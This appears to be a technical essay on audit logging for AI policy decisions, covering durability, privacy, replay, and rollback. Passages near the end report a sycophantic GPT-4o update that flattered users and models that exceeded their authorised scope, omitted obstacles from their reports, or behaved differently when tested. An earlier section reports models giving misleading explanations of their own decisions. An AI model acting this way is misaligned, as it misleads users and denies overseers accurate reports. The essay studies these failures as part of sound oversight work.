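A log entry reaches the disk in several steps. The program composes the entry in its own memory and hands it to the operating system, which holds it in memory too, so that it can write many entries at once. A command called a flush makes the operating system send the entry to the drive. The drive may keep it briefly in a cache before storing it permanently. Until then, a different failure can destroy the entry at each step:

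| Where the entry is | What can still destroy it |
|---|---|
| The program's memory | A crash of the program |
| The operating system's memory | A power cut or a crash of the whole computer |
| The drive's cache | A power cut, unless the cache has backup power |
| Permanent storage | Failure of the drive itself |

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why every design must either make the user wait until the record is flushed to storage or risk losing the record. If the system answers first, the user has an answer whose only record is in memory until the flush finishes, and a crash in that interval erases it. A faster queue shortens the interval but cannot remove it, and neither can any cryptographic proof.

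Copying entries to a second computer doesn't avoid the problem, because the system must either wait for the copy or risk losing entries it hasn't yet copied. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes record-keeping software for agents that keeps such a copy. When Arslan killed the main program while writes were under way and switched to the copy, one write in 40 was missing, although the software had already confirmed it.

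Even after a flush completes, whether the record is safely stored depends on the hardware. PostgreSQL's *Reliability and the Write-Ahead Log* says that many solid-state drives do not carry out flush commands by default. An operator with such a drive could wait for every record to be flushed and still lose some in a power cut.

### Shaw's experiment with crashes

Shaw tested the decision point in a product called Oathpost. The decision point writes each decision to a hash chain in a PostgreSQL database, with a separate chain for each customer organisation, and builds its answer only after the database confirms the save. If any step fails, it returns an error instead of a decision.

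Shaw calls the record complete if it has five properties:

- Every decision that a client received has exactly one record, with the same outcome.
- No request has more than one decision record.
- Every decision record belongs to a request that a client really sent.
- The chain verifies.
- When the decision point gives no answer, a fail-closed client refuses the action. A fail-open client may go ahead, but every action it carries out leaves either a decision record or a note that the record is missing.

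Shaw tested the first four properties in 70 runs of 75 seconds, at about 30 requests a second. Five runs had no fault, and the rest covered 13 types of fault, with five runs for each type. The faults included killing the database, cutting the network to it, filling its storage and killing the decision point itself. The test program separately recorded what it sent and received, and a checker compared this with the chain afterwards.

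The program sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. The checker found every one of those decisions in the chain exactly once, and all 70 chains passed verification. When the storage filled up, the system kept deciding for a few seconds in the remaining space and then refused every request. It recovered within about a second after Shaw freed the space.

A checker that finds nothing might be broken, so Shaw added a control, changing one database setting so that PostgreSQL confirmed each save before flushing it to disk. When Shaw killed the database in five runs, it lost the records of 7 decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, because the missing entries were the newest ones. With the normal setting, the same crash lost nothing in five runs.

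According to PostgreSQL's *Asynchronous Commit*, the faster setting, which does not wait for a record to be saved, would be wrong for recording the cash that a bank's machine pays out but acceptable for logging events. If an operator has to account for refunds, a refund receipt is like the bank's cash record, even though an engineer might classify it as event logging, because the money has gone whether or not the record survives.

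The result is good but limited evidence that saving the record first works. Shaw tested each type of fault in only five runs, and records are most at risk in the few hundred milliseconds around a crash, so 125,112 decisions without a loss are weaker evidence than they would be if the risk were spread evenly. Shaw also wrote both the system and the checker, and stopped programs rather than cutting the power.

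Shaw also assumed an honest operator. At times, no signed checkpoint yet covered several hundred of the newest entries, and a dishonest operator could have deleted them. The design records only requests that reach the decision point, so it would have missed Anthropic's contractor conversations.

### A recorded decision may never have been carried out

Saving first can leave records of decisions that never took effect. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests got no answer even though the chain contained a decision for them. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the product's own client software would already have stopped waiting. One request got an error although the database had saved an "allow".

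Suppose this happens to the 450-dollar refund. The chain shows that the decision point allowed it, but the assistant's software had timed out and refused it, so the customer never got the money. An auditor who added up the allowed refunds would get too high a total. A reviewer looking for everyone who got a dangerous answer might include people who saw only an error message. This is safer than missing people, because the reviewer can remove names from the list but could not have added people without a record.

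No decision point can prevent this on its own, because the connection can fail after the save and before the answer arrives. Shaw suggests that the client send its deadline with the request, so that the decision point can refuse once the deadline has passed. This would make late decisions rarer, but Shaw has not tested it. Shaw also concludes from reading the code that a client that retried after a misleading error could leave two decision records for one call.

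The system where an action was due to happen can show whether it did. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this with agent software that changed support tickets and similar records in a test system. Xu crashed the software after a change had gone through but before the software had recorded that it was complete. After a restart, the full version checked the test system for the change and settled all 100 cases in which Xu could confirm the fault. A version without this check never repeated a change, but it left all 100 cases uncertain.

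To confirm the refund, the operator would have to check the payment company's records. A chat answer is harder to confirm, because the operator's server can record that it sent the text but not that the user read it.

### What waiting costs

Beshane measured how much waiting slows the system, using a single computer, one simple written rule and four requests in progress at a time. When the system answered without flushing the record to storage, it handled about 27,193 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it flushed every record before answering, it handled about 242 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds.

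Shaw's complete decision point was slower still. For one customer organisation, it handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second, so the median is only a rough guide.

Both systems put their records in strict order, so they can add only one at a time. If adding a record takes $t$ seconds, one chain can accept at most $1/t$ records a second. Shaw's chain was busy for about 13 milliseconds per record, which gives

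$$\frac{1}{0.013} \approx 77 \text{ records a second.}$$

More simultaneous requests only lengthen the queue. In Beshane's test, going from one worker to eight left the rate at about 243 a second, while the median delay rose from 4 to 32 milliseconds.

A faster drive would give Shaw's system only a limited speedup, because the flush took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. The rest went on messages between the decision point and the database and probably on preparing each record. Shaw estimates that moving the database farther away, adding 3 milliseconds to each exchange, would roughly halve the rate. Separate chains help more than a faster drive. Four customers with their own chains and decision points together completed about three times as many decisions as one customer.

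Another remedy is to save many records with one flush. PostgreSQL has a setting that delays a flush slightly so that it can include other changes arriving at about the same time. Arslan's software shares flushes in a similar way and wrote 83,765 entries a second when 64 programs sent them at once. But the test used a virtual disk that may have confirmed flushes it had not carried out. Shaw's system can't save several of one customer's records with one flush, because it locks the chain until each flush finishes.

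Whether these rates are enough depends on the operator. At 58.5 decisions a second, one chain could handle about 5 million a day. Anthropic's contractor platforms averaged fewer than 5 exchanges a second. A single workload at the payment company PayPal has reached 1,000 requests a second, which would need about 17 chains like Shaw's.

The delay matters less when a language model is involved. Arslan ran invented loan applications through a real model and found that record-keeping took a median of 81 to 126 milliseconds per application, depending on the test, while the model took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. A customer would hardly notice the added delay. However, none of these studies used traffic from a consumer assistant, and all the timings for saved records come from single machines.

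Faults are more disruptive than the routine delay. When Shaw slowed the database connection by 50 milliseconds in each direction, only 354 of the 2,882 requests sent during the fault received a decision. The database was still working, but requests waited so long for their turn that most of them failed.

### The case for carrying on without the log

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's AI gateway, which keeps serving requests when logging fails. The gateway passes requests from more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications to AI models, and it can carry over 2,000 voice calls at once. It refuses a request if it cannot check whether the caller may use the model, and it doesn't send the prompt if a required check for private data fails. But if the monitoring system goes down, requests continue as normal,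 on the principle that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage".

This is a reasonable position for a customer service line. Cutting off 2,000 callers because a log server has failed is certain to do harm, while a missing record does harm only if someone later needs it. The gateway also keeps enforcing its rules during a logging failure. An assistant could likewise keep applying its classification rule while the log is down.

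The gateway's first design shows the risk. It kept usage records in a queue in memory and lost some of them without any warning in four situations:

- The queue was full.
- The software had used up its attempts to send a record.
- A server was shutting down.
- The user disconnected before the end of the response.

Open Policy Agent's memory buffer can lose decisions in similar ways. PayPal's engineers moved the record to the access log of the proxy, the program that all traffic passes through. The proxy logs even interrupted and refused requests, and if it crashes, only a few seconds of entries can now be lost. The gateway still doesn't make users wait for their records to be saved, but its losses are much smaller and have a known limit.

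The lost records showed who used which model and what it cost. PayPal could tolerate a few gaps in its billing data more easily than an operator could tolerate a missing receipt for a disputed refund.

HashiCorp made the opposite choice for Vault, a widely used program that stores passwords and encryption keys. *Audit Devices* explains that once an operator has turned on audit logging, Vault completes no request until it has saved a log entry in at least one place. If the only log is blocked, Vault stops responding. *Recover blocked audit devices* says a network outage can cause this. An operator can reduce the risk by setting up a second log in another place.

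HashiCorp's reason is that an attacker could otherwise block the log and then act without leaving a trace. This is a stronger argument than the risk of accidents, because an attacker can choose when to block the log. Shaw's control lost an average of one or two decisions per crash at 30 requests a second. Losing that many at random would hardly change a count of the people a faulty rule affected, and would seldom remove the record of a disputed refund.

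Stopping the service protects the record only if it happens before the action. Xu's software saves part of its evidence after sending the action. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, because the software does not mark actions complete without evidence. It could not undo the changes it had already made.

Xu's full version also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one. A version that only refused actions without valid permission was no slower than the simplest and blocked all the unauthorised actions in the test. Refusing an action when a rule cannot be checked therefore adds little delay, and most of the slowdown comes from the records and the recovery system.

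### Marking gaps and setting the rule by the stakes

Waiting for a record and refusing to act without one are separate choices. Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many computers, has three audit log settings, defined in its source file *audit.go*. The first collects entries in memory and sends them later. The second delays each response until the log has processed the entry. The third also delays the response, and rejects the whole request if logging fails when the request arrives.

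An operator that wants to keep serving can at least mark the gaps in its log. In Shaw's system, a fail-open client that gets no decision writes a gap marker to a local file and flushes it before letting the action go ahead, then sends the marker to the main log later. The marker does not depend on the database that has just failed, and a flushed write to a local file took about 0.09 milliseconds in Shaw's test.

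Shaw checked this with 17,810 calls through the product's client software while killing the database, the decision point or a cache that holds counters. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow". Every fail-open call that ran left a decision record, a gap marker or both. The 65 calls with both occurred during the cache failure, when the decision point finished its work after the client had stopped waiting. Adding the two kinds of record together would count those calls twice, so Shaw suggests linking each marker to any decision for the same call.

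The profile by Gomes Marques records only how many receipts are missing after an outage, whereas these markers identify each call. But a call with only a marker went ahead without a decision, so a search by policy version won't find it, and someone has to review it separately. Shaw did not test what happens to the markers if the client itself crashes.

Each signed receipt in Beshane's system has a field, `durable`, which is true if the system flushed the record to the drive before answering and false if it did not. An operator can therefore choose the faster setting, which does not wait for the flush, without claiming that the record is safe. If a crash erases the operator's copy, a customer who kept a receipt marked "false" still has signed evidence of the decision. A receipt marked "true" is only as reliable as the drive, and it does not show that the operator has a second copy elsewhere.

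Some designers would let the stakes of an action determine whether it must wait for its record. Shaw describes one Internet-Draft that requires a record before any high-risk action, and another under which actions should generally proceed if software that only observes them fails. Tracekit, a prototype that Shaw also describes, lets an operator choose what happens for each class of tool when a record cannot be saved. An assistant could then refuse refunds but keep answering questions about opening hours, marking the gap in its records.

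Xu argues that the software should make this choice explicit. By default, Oathpost lets actions go ahead with a gap marker, so an operator who never looked at the setting could find that the assistant had paid refunds during an outage without any decision from the policy.

Setting the rule by the stakes works well for tools, because the operator knows in advance that a refund moves money. It works less well for chat answers, where the classifier has to judge the stakes from what the user asked. If it wrongly scores a dangerous question as harmless, the answer also gets the weakest record-keeping, even though a reviewer would most need the record in that case.

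An operator can avoid this by saving the record before every answer, whatever the classifier's score. For a check on the user's question, the save can run while the model prepares its reply, so the user waits longer only if the save takes more time than the model needs to produce its first words. The operator still has to decide whether the assistant should stop answering when the storage fails.

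## How much content to keep so that a past decision can be checked

A reviewer has to read a biology question to judge whether a classifier was right to block it. But keeping every question for this purpose creates the store of private conversations that defenders of short records warn about.

Operators have roughly four options. The last three also include the metadata in the first row.

| What the operator keeps | What a reviewer can conclude | What a thief could learn |
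|---|---|---|
| Metadata only: time, versions, category, score, outcome | Which decisions a version made, but seldom whether they were right | Who used the assistant, and how the rule sorted their requests |
| A plain hash of the content | Whether a text that someone supplies is the one the rule judged | Any content short or predictable enough to guess |
| A salted commitment to each field | The same, one field at a time | No content, unless the thief also gets the salts |
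| The full content, encrypted, until an expiry date | Whether the decision was right | Everything, if the thief also gets the key before the expiry date |

If the operator set the threshold wrongly, reviewers can use the scores in the metadata to find the affected requests, but they need the content of the requests to check whether the classifier misclassified them. With metadata alone, a reviewer could list everyone version 12 blocked, but could not tell a student from someone trying to grow a pathogen. Metadata can also be private, since an entry that puts a named user in the category "self-harm" reveals a good deal about them even if the message isn't kept.

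### Why a plain hash can give the content away

Beshane's prototype stores a hash of each prompt instead of its text. If a user complains about a refusal and supplies the text, the reviewer can hash it and confirm that the rule was applied to exactly those words. This works only if someone still has the exact text and supplies it, so a hash seldom helps with false negatives.

A hash also protects short messages poorly, as Beshane acknowledges. Suppose an insurer's assistant asks for a date of birth and the log keeps the SHA-256 hash of the reply. A century has about 36,525 dates, so someone who steals the log can hash them all and see which result matches. At a million hashes a second, a modest rate, this takes about 0.04 seconds.

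Longer messages are safer only if they are hard to predict. An employer who suspects that a worker asked "How do I report my manager?" can hash that sentence and look for the hash in the log. Farley's optional field for large inputs makes guessing easier because it records the number of bytes next to an unsalted hash. The field can also include a preview of the first 256 characters, which would reproduce the whole of a short question such as "What is protein?" This seems to conflict with Farley's own ban on prompts in receipts.

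### Commitments that open one field at a time

Farley's salted commitments prevent this kind of guessing by giving each field its own random salt of at least 16 bytes. For a field with name $n$, salt $s$ and value $v$, the software computes

$$c = H(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, \mathrm{canon}(n, s, v))$$

where $\mathrm{canon}$ again means conversion to a standard form, and the zero byte marks the result as a field and not an inner node of the Merkle tree. The thief now has to guess the salt as well as the date of birth, and a 16-byte salt has $2^{128}$ possible values. Including the name prevents the operator from presenting the value of one field as the value of another.

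The operator opens a field by giving the reviewer its name, value and salt, along with the few hashes needed to recompute the root in the signed receipt. Suppose a hiring assistant rejected an applicant after reading an outdated company policy. The operator could open the field that holds the policy without opening the applicant's CV. The reviewer could then confirm that nobody had replaced the recorded policy since the receipt was signed.

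A commitment contains no content, so someone still has to keep the values and the salts. An operator that loses either one cannot open the field, and an operator that does not want to open it can falsely claim such a loss. The salts also need to be stored apart from the log, because a thief with both could test guesses at the values against the commitments.

Reviewers need the full content to look for mistakes that nobody has reported. An operator could limit the loss of privacy by keeping the full text of a random 1% of conversations. On a busy service, this would give a fair estimate of the error rate, but reviewers would find few of the people affected. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the check missed 22 harmful ones, and a 1% sample would include 0.2 of them on average.

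### Erasing the content while the chain still verifies

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link. *aiAuthZ* keeps the content out of the chain, so the content can be deleted on its expiry date without breaking any links. Each row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, but not the encrypted columns that hold the message, the tool's inputs and its results.

When the retention period ends, the software empties the encrypted columns and marks the row as redacted. It never deletes the row, and it adds an entry to the chain to record the redaction. The chain still verifies because nothing that went into a hash has changed. Encrypting each person's content with a separate key and then destroying the key has the same effect, and also makes backup copies unreadable.

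After the content is erased, a reviewer can still show that a decision was made, when, and what the outcome was, but can no longer read the request, judge whether the rule sorted it correctly, or run it through a corrected classifier. If someone finds a fault in the classifier's weights a month later, the operator may know who the faulty version blocked but not who it blocked by mistake.

Some content can survive the erasure. *aiAuthZ* records reasons such as "path_denied:/etc/passwd", which contains the name of the file the agent tried to open. A file name like "divorce-petition.pdf" would presumably stay in the log. The design also hashes messages without a salt, so if the chain keeps that digest, anyone could still test a guess at a short message. Adding a salt and deleting it with the content would fix this, but a user who had kept the original message could then no longer prove that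 it was the one the operator judged without a copy of the salt.

### When a replay gives the same answer

If the operator has kept everything, a reviewer can replay the request, meaning run it again under a stated policy version. A fixed written rule, such as Beshane's test policy, which looks for patterns in the text, always gives the same result for the same input. If the replayed result differs from the logged one, either the log is wrong or the reviewer used the wrong input or rule.

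Language models are less predictable. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing partly at random among likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely token. In theory, the same request should then give the same answer.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that rerunning a prompt at temperature zero does not always produce the same answer. The company asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 that gave it as "New York City".

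The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

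Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that batch size no longer affected the output. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the new kernels, up from 26. It took 55 seconds without an improved version of one kernel.

A verdict has fewer chances to change between runs than a long text does, because it is much shorter. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of runs with the same prompt, batched with different requests, produced identical text only 52.59% of the time. But of 188 requests for a tool call, only two led to a different call.

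Other tests have found higher rates for verdicts:

- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that small open models changed their decision to answer or refuse 7.8% of the time at temperature zero, and 19.4% at temperature one.
- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.
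- Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four such judges ten times each at temperature zero. The rate ranged from 0.13% to about 10%, depending on the judge. On the items where the main judge ever wavered, it was around 40%.

Judging two answers is a different task from classifying a request, but both end in a short verdict that is least stable on close cases, which are also the cases people are most likely to dispute. A reviewer who replays a borderline refusal once and gets an answer instead has learned little. The reviewer should run it several times under both the old version and the new one, to see how often the old version's verdict changes between runs. A classifier that only outputs a score should be steadier, since a rounding difference changes the decision only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

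### Ways to make replay more reliable

Operators can now get repeatable answers with a fairly small slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for running models, that cut the number of different outputs in 50 trials from as many as 18 to one. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the batch instead of rewriting the kernels. In a widely used serving program, one version of their method increased response time by about 5 to 7%, while batch-independent kernels more than doubled it.

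*BlockLock*'s guarantee holds only for one fixed set of hardware and software, so a replay on next year's chips might still differ. The original decision also has to run in the repeatable mode, because switching it on later cannot show how the batch affected that decision. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing repeatability only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. An operator cannot know in advance which refusals people will dispute, but it could use the mode for every classifier call and not for the much larger main model.

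Another approach is to replay a decision without running the model again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash of the whole request and returns the stored response during a replay. A reviewer can then reliably check what the surrounding software did with a verdict, such as whether it applied the right threshold, but not whether the verdict itself was right. If the reviewer changes the policy text in the prompt, the hash changes too, and no stored response will match it.

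A reviewer can also accept small differences between the logged output and a rerun, and check whether the logged output is plausible. *DiFR* (2025) compares logged tokens with a trusted run that uses the same random seed. This detects almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider secretly used a compressed copy of the model. A one-word verdict is far too short for this test, but a variant that also stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal activity needs only two tokens.

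None of this proves that the original run happened. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents a way to prove that a model produces a given output under standard settings, but cautions that such a proof is not evidence of an earlier run.

### What to store for a faithful replay

| Item | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model build, with the serving software and type of chip | The same weights can give different results elsewhere |
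| Full prompt, as the model received it | The user's last message leaves out instructions, earlier turns and stored memory |
| Policy text | A model that reads a written policy may respond to small changes of wording |
| Threshold | The same score can lead to a different outcome |
| Temperature, random seed and other output settings | They affect which token the model picks |
| Tool definitions, inputs and results | A tool may return something different today |
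| Retrieved documents | Someone may have edited or removed a web page |

The last two rows are easy to neglect. The logs behind *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) kept the names of the tools that an agent used, but not always their inputs and results, which ruled out a fuller replay. Also, when the software could not find a decision in the model's output, it filled in a default such as "investigate" without marking it as a default in the log. This would be a problem for any classifier, because a reviewer could mistake a formatting error for the model's decision.

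*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Storing all of it is expensive, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that retrieved documents and tool results may be large or sensitive. To replay the decision about one blocked e-mail faithfully, the operator might have to keep the whole thread, including messages from people who never used the assistant.

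An operator that rents its model from another company cannot store the weights. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. Similarly, a reviewer with a complete record of a request from last year may be unable to rerun it because the model is no longer available.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

A model can change while keeping its name, so the test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the model name it requested and the one the provider reported. A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 showed that, even when the two names match, they can be insufficient to check a past decision.

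Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) reports that from 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server and got a worse response.

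The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. A log entry reading "Sonnet 4" would have been correct for both groups, so a reviewer would have needed the server's configuration in each record to tell them apart.

Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. In one, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. This fault caused a step in choosing the next token to return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A reviewer who replayed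 a bad answer and got a good one could easily have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic could not reproduce this fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. The company gives privacy as one reason for the delay. Its internal controls limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not see the examples they needed to find the faults. The company also blames its tests, which missed the problem, and the confusing mix of symptoms across platforms.

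This is evidence that privacy controls can slow a diagnosis, though Anthropic does not estimate by how much. Besides keeping more content, another possible remedy was to name the type of server in each record, so that engineers could count complaints by server type without reading any conversations. For faults that metadata could not explain, Anthropic asks users to report bad answers, which gives engineers the text with the user's consent.

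### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

A model asked for its reasons after a decision may make some up, so keeping its explanation in place of the content is risky, though it might save space and protect privacy. A classifier that is a language model can easily add a sentence such as "blocked because the attached file describes how to grow a pathogen". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes such an explanation from replay, which runs the decision again on the recorded inputs.

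*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own decision. Models probably do not examine their own workings when they explain themselves. Asking for an explanation can change the decision. Models can also produce coherent but misleading reasons, for instance to please the user. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own account last as evidence, below internal logs, repeated runs, inspection of the model and outside records.

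The explanations are not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. They showed a second model the answer and asked it to predict what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

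$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations removed every wrong prediction. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations might raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to between 82% and 87%. The models' own explanations helped more than those written by other, stronger models, which suggests that the models' explanations of themselves draw on some self-knowledge.

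But between 5 and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Anyone who filed the first explanation as the reason for the decision would have recorded a principle the model did not follow.

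A reviewer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If the classifier's explanation cites the attached file as the reason for its decision, the reviewer can remove the file and run the request several more times. This test requires the original request and the file, so an operator that has kept only the explanation cannot run it.

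## Why a deployed policy must be reversible, and what reversal cannot repair

When a reviewer replays a blocked question and finds that the classifier was wrong, the same classifier is still sorting other people's requests. The operator needs to stop it quickly, usually before anyone understands what caused the error. The operator can do that only if it has kept an earlier version that still works.

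Even a well-tested policy must be reversible, because testers can only try the requests they think of. Some faults are also errors of judgement that no test would flag, like the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that Anthropic abandoned after a day. A new rule takes effect everywhere at once, so an assistant that misreads a refund policy makes mistakes for every customer, whereas a clerk who misreads it makes them at only one desk.

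### How wrong decisions add up

The number of wrong decisions depends on how busy the assistant is, how often the fault matters and how long the rule stays in force:

$$N = r \times e \times (t_d + t_w)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests an hour, $e$ the share that the fault causes the rule to decide wrongly, $t_d$ the hours until the operator detects the fault, and $t_w$ the hours it then takes to withdraw the rule. With 100,000 requests an hour, an error rate of 0.2%, 60 hours to detection and 24 hours to withdrawal, the total is

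$$100{,}000 \times 0.002 \times (60 + 24) = 16{,}800.$$

If the operator could withdraw the rule in one hour, the total would fall to 12,200 errors. Almost all of them would happen before anyone noticed the fault, so fast rollback helps much less without fast detection.

Slow detection matters most for false negatives. At this volume, a rule that allows a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000 makes one such mistake an hour, or 2,160 in 90 days. The formula also counts every error equally, although one dangerous answer could do more harm than thousands of blocked questions about protein.

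### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains the model by rating its responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

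The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put prepared questions to the model, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on the same kind of feedback had probably pushed the model towards flattery, so it could be expected to do well on this test.

Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

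| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The fault is clear, and late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

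OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and one or two more to withdraw the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had sent only one message a week, ChatGPT would have answered about 3 million messages an hour. A fault affecting 0.1% of those answers would have produced about 70,000 bad ones during the 24-hour rollback alone. OpenAI did not give the actual number.

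The case supports keeping the old version ready. On 2 May, OpenAI still described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. If it had needed to understand and retrain the model before acting, the faulty version would have stayed in use longer.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and let some users opt in to trying updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would now announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It also acknowledged that "our evals won't catch everything" before release.

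### The case for stopping faults before release

Some people would put most of the effort into checks before release, because a fault caught then never affects users. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model fell short on staying within the scope its user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on tests of both.

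In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o rollback.

Stopping this fault early was especially valuable because users would have struggled to detect it. People can see when a model is flattering them, but if an agent does more than its user asked and leaves that out of its report, the user may not find out for months. By then, some of its actions might be impossible to reverse.

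Holding a model back has drawbacks, though. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Jain on the trade-off between keeping a model within scope and making it so lazy that it gives up when a task gets difficult. A strict check can therefore favour a model that does too little. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, accepts the decision but objects to a private company making it.

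OpenAI released a successor in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the safety document for the two new models. They performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the version already in use, on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Refusing one release did not fully protect users from this kind of fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, passing a release check is weaker evidence of how it will behave for users, and the operator will need rollback more often.

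### A release check and a rollback compared

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same faults. The researchers trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole with two arms, and updated their control software over 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they replaced the newly trained version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights. They ran the whole series four times for each method, with different random seeds, so they tested each method on 12 damaged versions.

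The release check ran the new version and the current one 30 times each and released the new one only if its average reward, a score for how well the robot did the task, was no more than 10% lower. The rollback method released every version and restored the previous one if the reward then fell more than 15% below its recent level. A third group had neither protection.

| | Release check | Rollback | Neither |
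|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions caught | 12 of 12, before use | 9 of 12, after release | None |
| Undamaged versions rejected or withdrawn | 22.5% | None | None |
| Average drop in reward when damage was added | None | 17.6% | 14.5% |

The release check's perfect score was close to certain because Qin and colleagues had set the amount of noise so that the damage would exceed the check's 10% limit. The share of undamaged versions it rejected is more informative. That share ranged from none in two series to half in another, and nobody knows how many of the rejected versions were real improvements.

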